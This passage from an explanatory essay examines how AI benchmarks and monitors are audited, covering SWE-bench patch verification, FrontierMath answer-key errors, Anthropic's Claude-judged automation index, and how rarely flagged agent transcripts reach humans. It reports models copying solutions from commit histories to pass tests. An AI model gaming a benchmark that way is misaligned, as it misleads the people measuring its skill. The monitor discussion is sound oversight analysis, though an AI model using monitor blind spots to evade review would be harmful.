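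To find wrong patches that a verifier accepted, someone has to examine accepted patches. One way is to write more tests and run them on every patch that passed the old ones. For the registration task, an extra test could register a user with a token and no email address. An accepted patch that fails this test probably doesn't do what the description asks. But the new test is a verifier too, and it may be too strict. Checking that the official solution passes it helps but isn't enough, because the official solution would also pass a test that demands its particular details. A person therefore has to examine at least a sample of the patches that fail. The number of wrong patches confirmed this way is a minimum, because the extra tests may miss some.

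Engineers could instead read a random sample of accepted patches and apply the rule of three. This would also catch mistakes that nobody had thought to write a test for, if the engineers noticed them.

Even a correct patch can be misleading evidence of skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks language models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which are records of past code changes. These patches may have been correct, but passing the tests with them didn't show that the models could have written them.

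### An answer key with errors in 42% of problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and funded by OpenAI. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, such as a large whole number. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates an error rate of 7% for the original release.

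Both estimates turned out to be far too low. A notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrects 135 problems and removes 12. These 147 problems make up 42% of the previous 350.

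The difference between 5% and 42% is too large to be due to chance. Even if the 2024 subsample contained only 20 problems, the probability of finding at most one error at a true rate of 42% would be about 0.03%. The set has changed since then, and the two reviews may have counted errors differently, but the 2024 reviewers probably also missed many. If the true rate was already 42%, they caught only about one faulty problem in eight. Choosing the problems at random could not correct for errors the reviewers missed. Reworking every problem from scratch would have been very expensive, because a typical one takes a specialist hours to solve.

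Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All models score higher on the corrected version, and their rankings are similar. This suggests that most of the errors caused false rejections, as one would expect from a faulty answer key. The problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A model is therefore very unlikely to give a wrong answer that matches a wrong key, but it loses credit whenever it gives the right one. Examining failures is more informative here than for code, because few wrong answers pass.

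Epoch AI had already found some errors by following up individual failures, though far fewer than the systematic review found. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro revealed issues with two of the hardest problems. Across five models and settings, seven solutions should have received credit but hadn't. Epoch AI fixed both problems, but the June update still corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems.

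Epoch AI doesn't report an outside check of the corrected answers, but models' scores provide some evidence that they are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the hardest one. Because the answers are hard to guess, a match between a model's answer and the key suggests that both are right. This evidence would be weaker if the reviewers had used similar models to correct the key, since the model and the key could then share an error.

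### What the reviews cost

None of these audits gives its cost in hours or money, and Epoch AI does not say how many people reviewed each problem. For the reviews that OpenAI organised, the number of reviewers per problem gives the minimum number of individual reviews:

| Review | Problems | Reviewers per problem | Total reviews | Bound if random and faultless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 | 0.2% |
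| Audit of SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 | At least 6 | At least 828 | 2.2% |
| Engineers' audit of SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 | 1.0% |

The last column shows the upper bound that the rule of three would have put on the fault rate if the problems had been a random sample and the reviewers had found no faults. Faults are common enough here that reviewers would have found some in a random sample and could have estimated the rate instead. If 16% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed, a random sample of 138 problems would have been enough to estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. The 100 random tasks in the LessWrong audit would be enough to estimate a fault rate of 30% to within about 9 points, if the verdicts were reliable.

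OpenAI could also have spread the same work over more problems. The 828 reviews would have covered all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified once, with 328 left for second opinions. The 1,430 reviews would have covered all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro almost twice. Collecting several opinions on each reviewed problem makes the labels more reliable, but it left most problems in both benchmarks without a human review.

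More reviews do not always solve the problem. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each candidate for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 of the 500 problems they approved were flawed. An engineer who reads a test alongside the official solution may not notice that the test accepts only that solution. This flaw is much easier to see when a different correct solution fails the test, and in 2024 models had produced fewer good solutions to compare.

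### A laboratory's judge of its own automation

The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible because the benchmark's public tasks and tests are open to inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement whose underlying records are not open to inspection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track, among other things, how much of the company's AI research its own models carry out.

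The resulting index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

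IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge then assigned the automation levels. Neither news account gives an agreement rate between this judge and human raters, which readers need to decide how far to trust the 26% figure.

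The earlier formula for acceptance rate shows how much a judge's errors could matter. If the judge recognises 90% of the work that Claude really leads but also gives this rating to 10% of the rest, the true share is $(0.26-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)$, or 20%. If it gives the rating to 20% of the rest, the true share is only about 9%.

The February figure suggests that the judge was not that lenient then. If the same judge assessed that month's work, it rated less than 1% as led by Claude, so it can't have wrongly given that rating to more than about 1% of the work. But its error rate may have risen since. By August, most of the work was at AL3 or above, and tasks close to the boundary with AL4 are easier to misjudge. Some of the increase could therefore come from tasks that were close to AL4 but didn't reach it.

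Human raters could test this with less work than the SWE-bench audits took. They could assess all 378 of the finest-grained categories, or a random 100, using the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. If they agreed with Claude on 90 of the 100, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would be 82% to 95%. They should also report agreement near the boundary between AL3 and AL4 separately, because a high overall rate could come from easy cases.

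Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor its measurements of the share of work that Claude leads. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has already had extensive access to assess a related question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The two measures differ because Claude could lead much of the work without research going much faster, if the remaining work takes most of the time.

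METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement suggests that METR is independent, but readers who can't see the evidence still have to trust METR's judgment of it.

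### Which alarms people see

The same Anthropic publication gives figures for the automated monitors that check the company's AI agents. According to Mint, one monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach human reviewers.

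People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and only those that the automated system ranks as most urgent. Their reviews can show how many of these alarms are justified, but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed. The block rate doesn't show this either, because it could be low either because harmful actions are rare or because the monitors miss most of them.

A random sample of unflagged transcripts would avoid this problem, but it would need to be large. Ruling out a rate of one harmful transcript in 10,000 would require checking about 30,000 transcripts and finding nothing harmful. Planting harmful actions, as in Rahman's contract for monitors, would require far fewer labels to measure how often the monitors catch actions of the planted kind.
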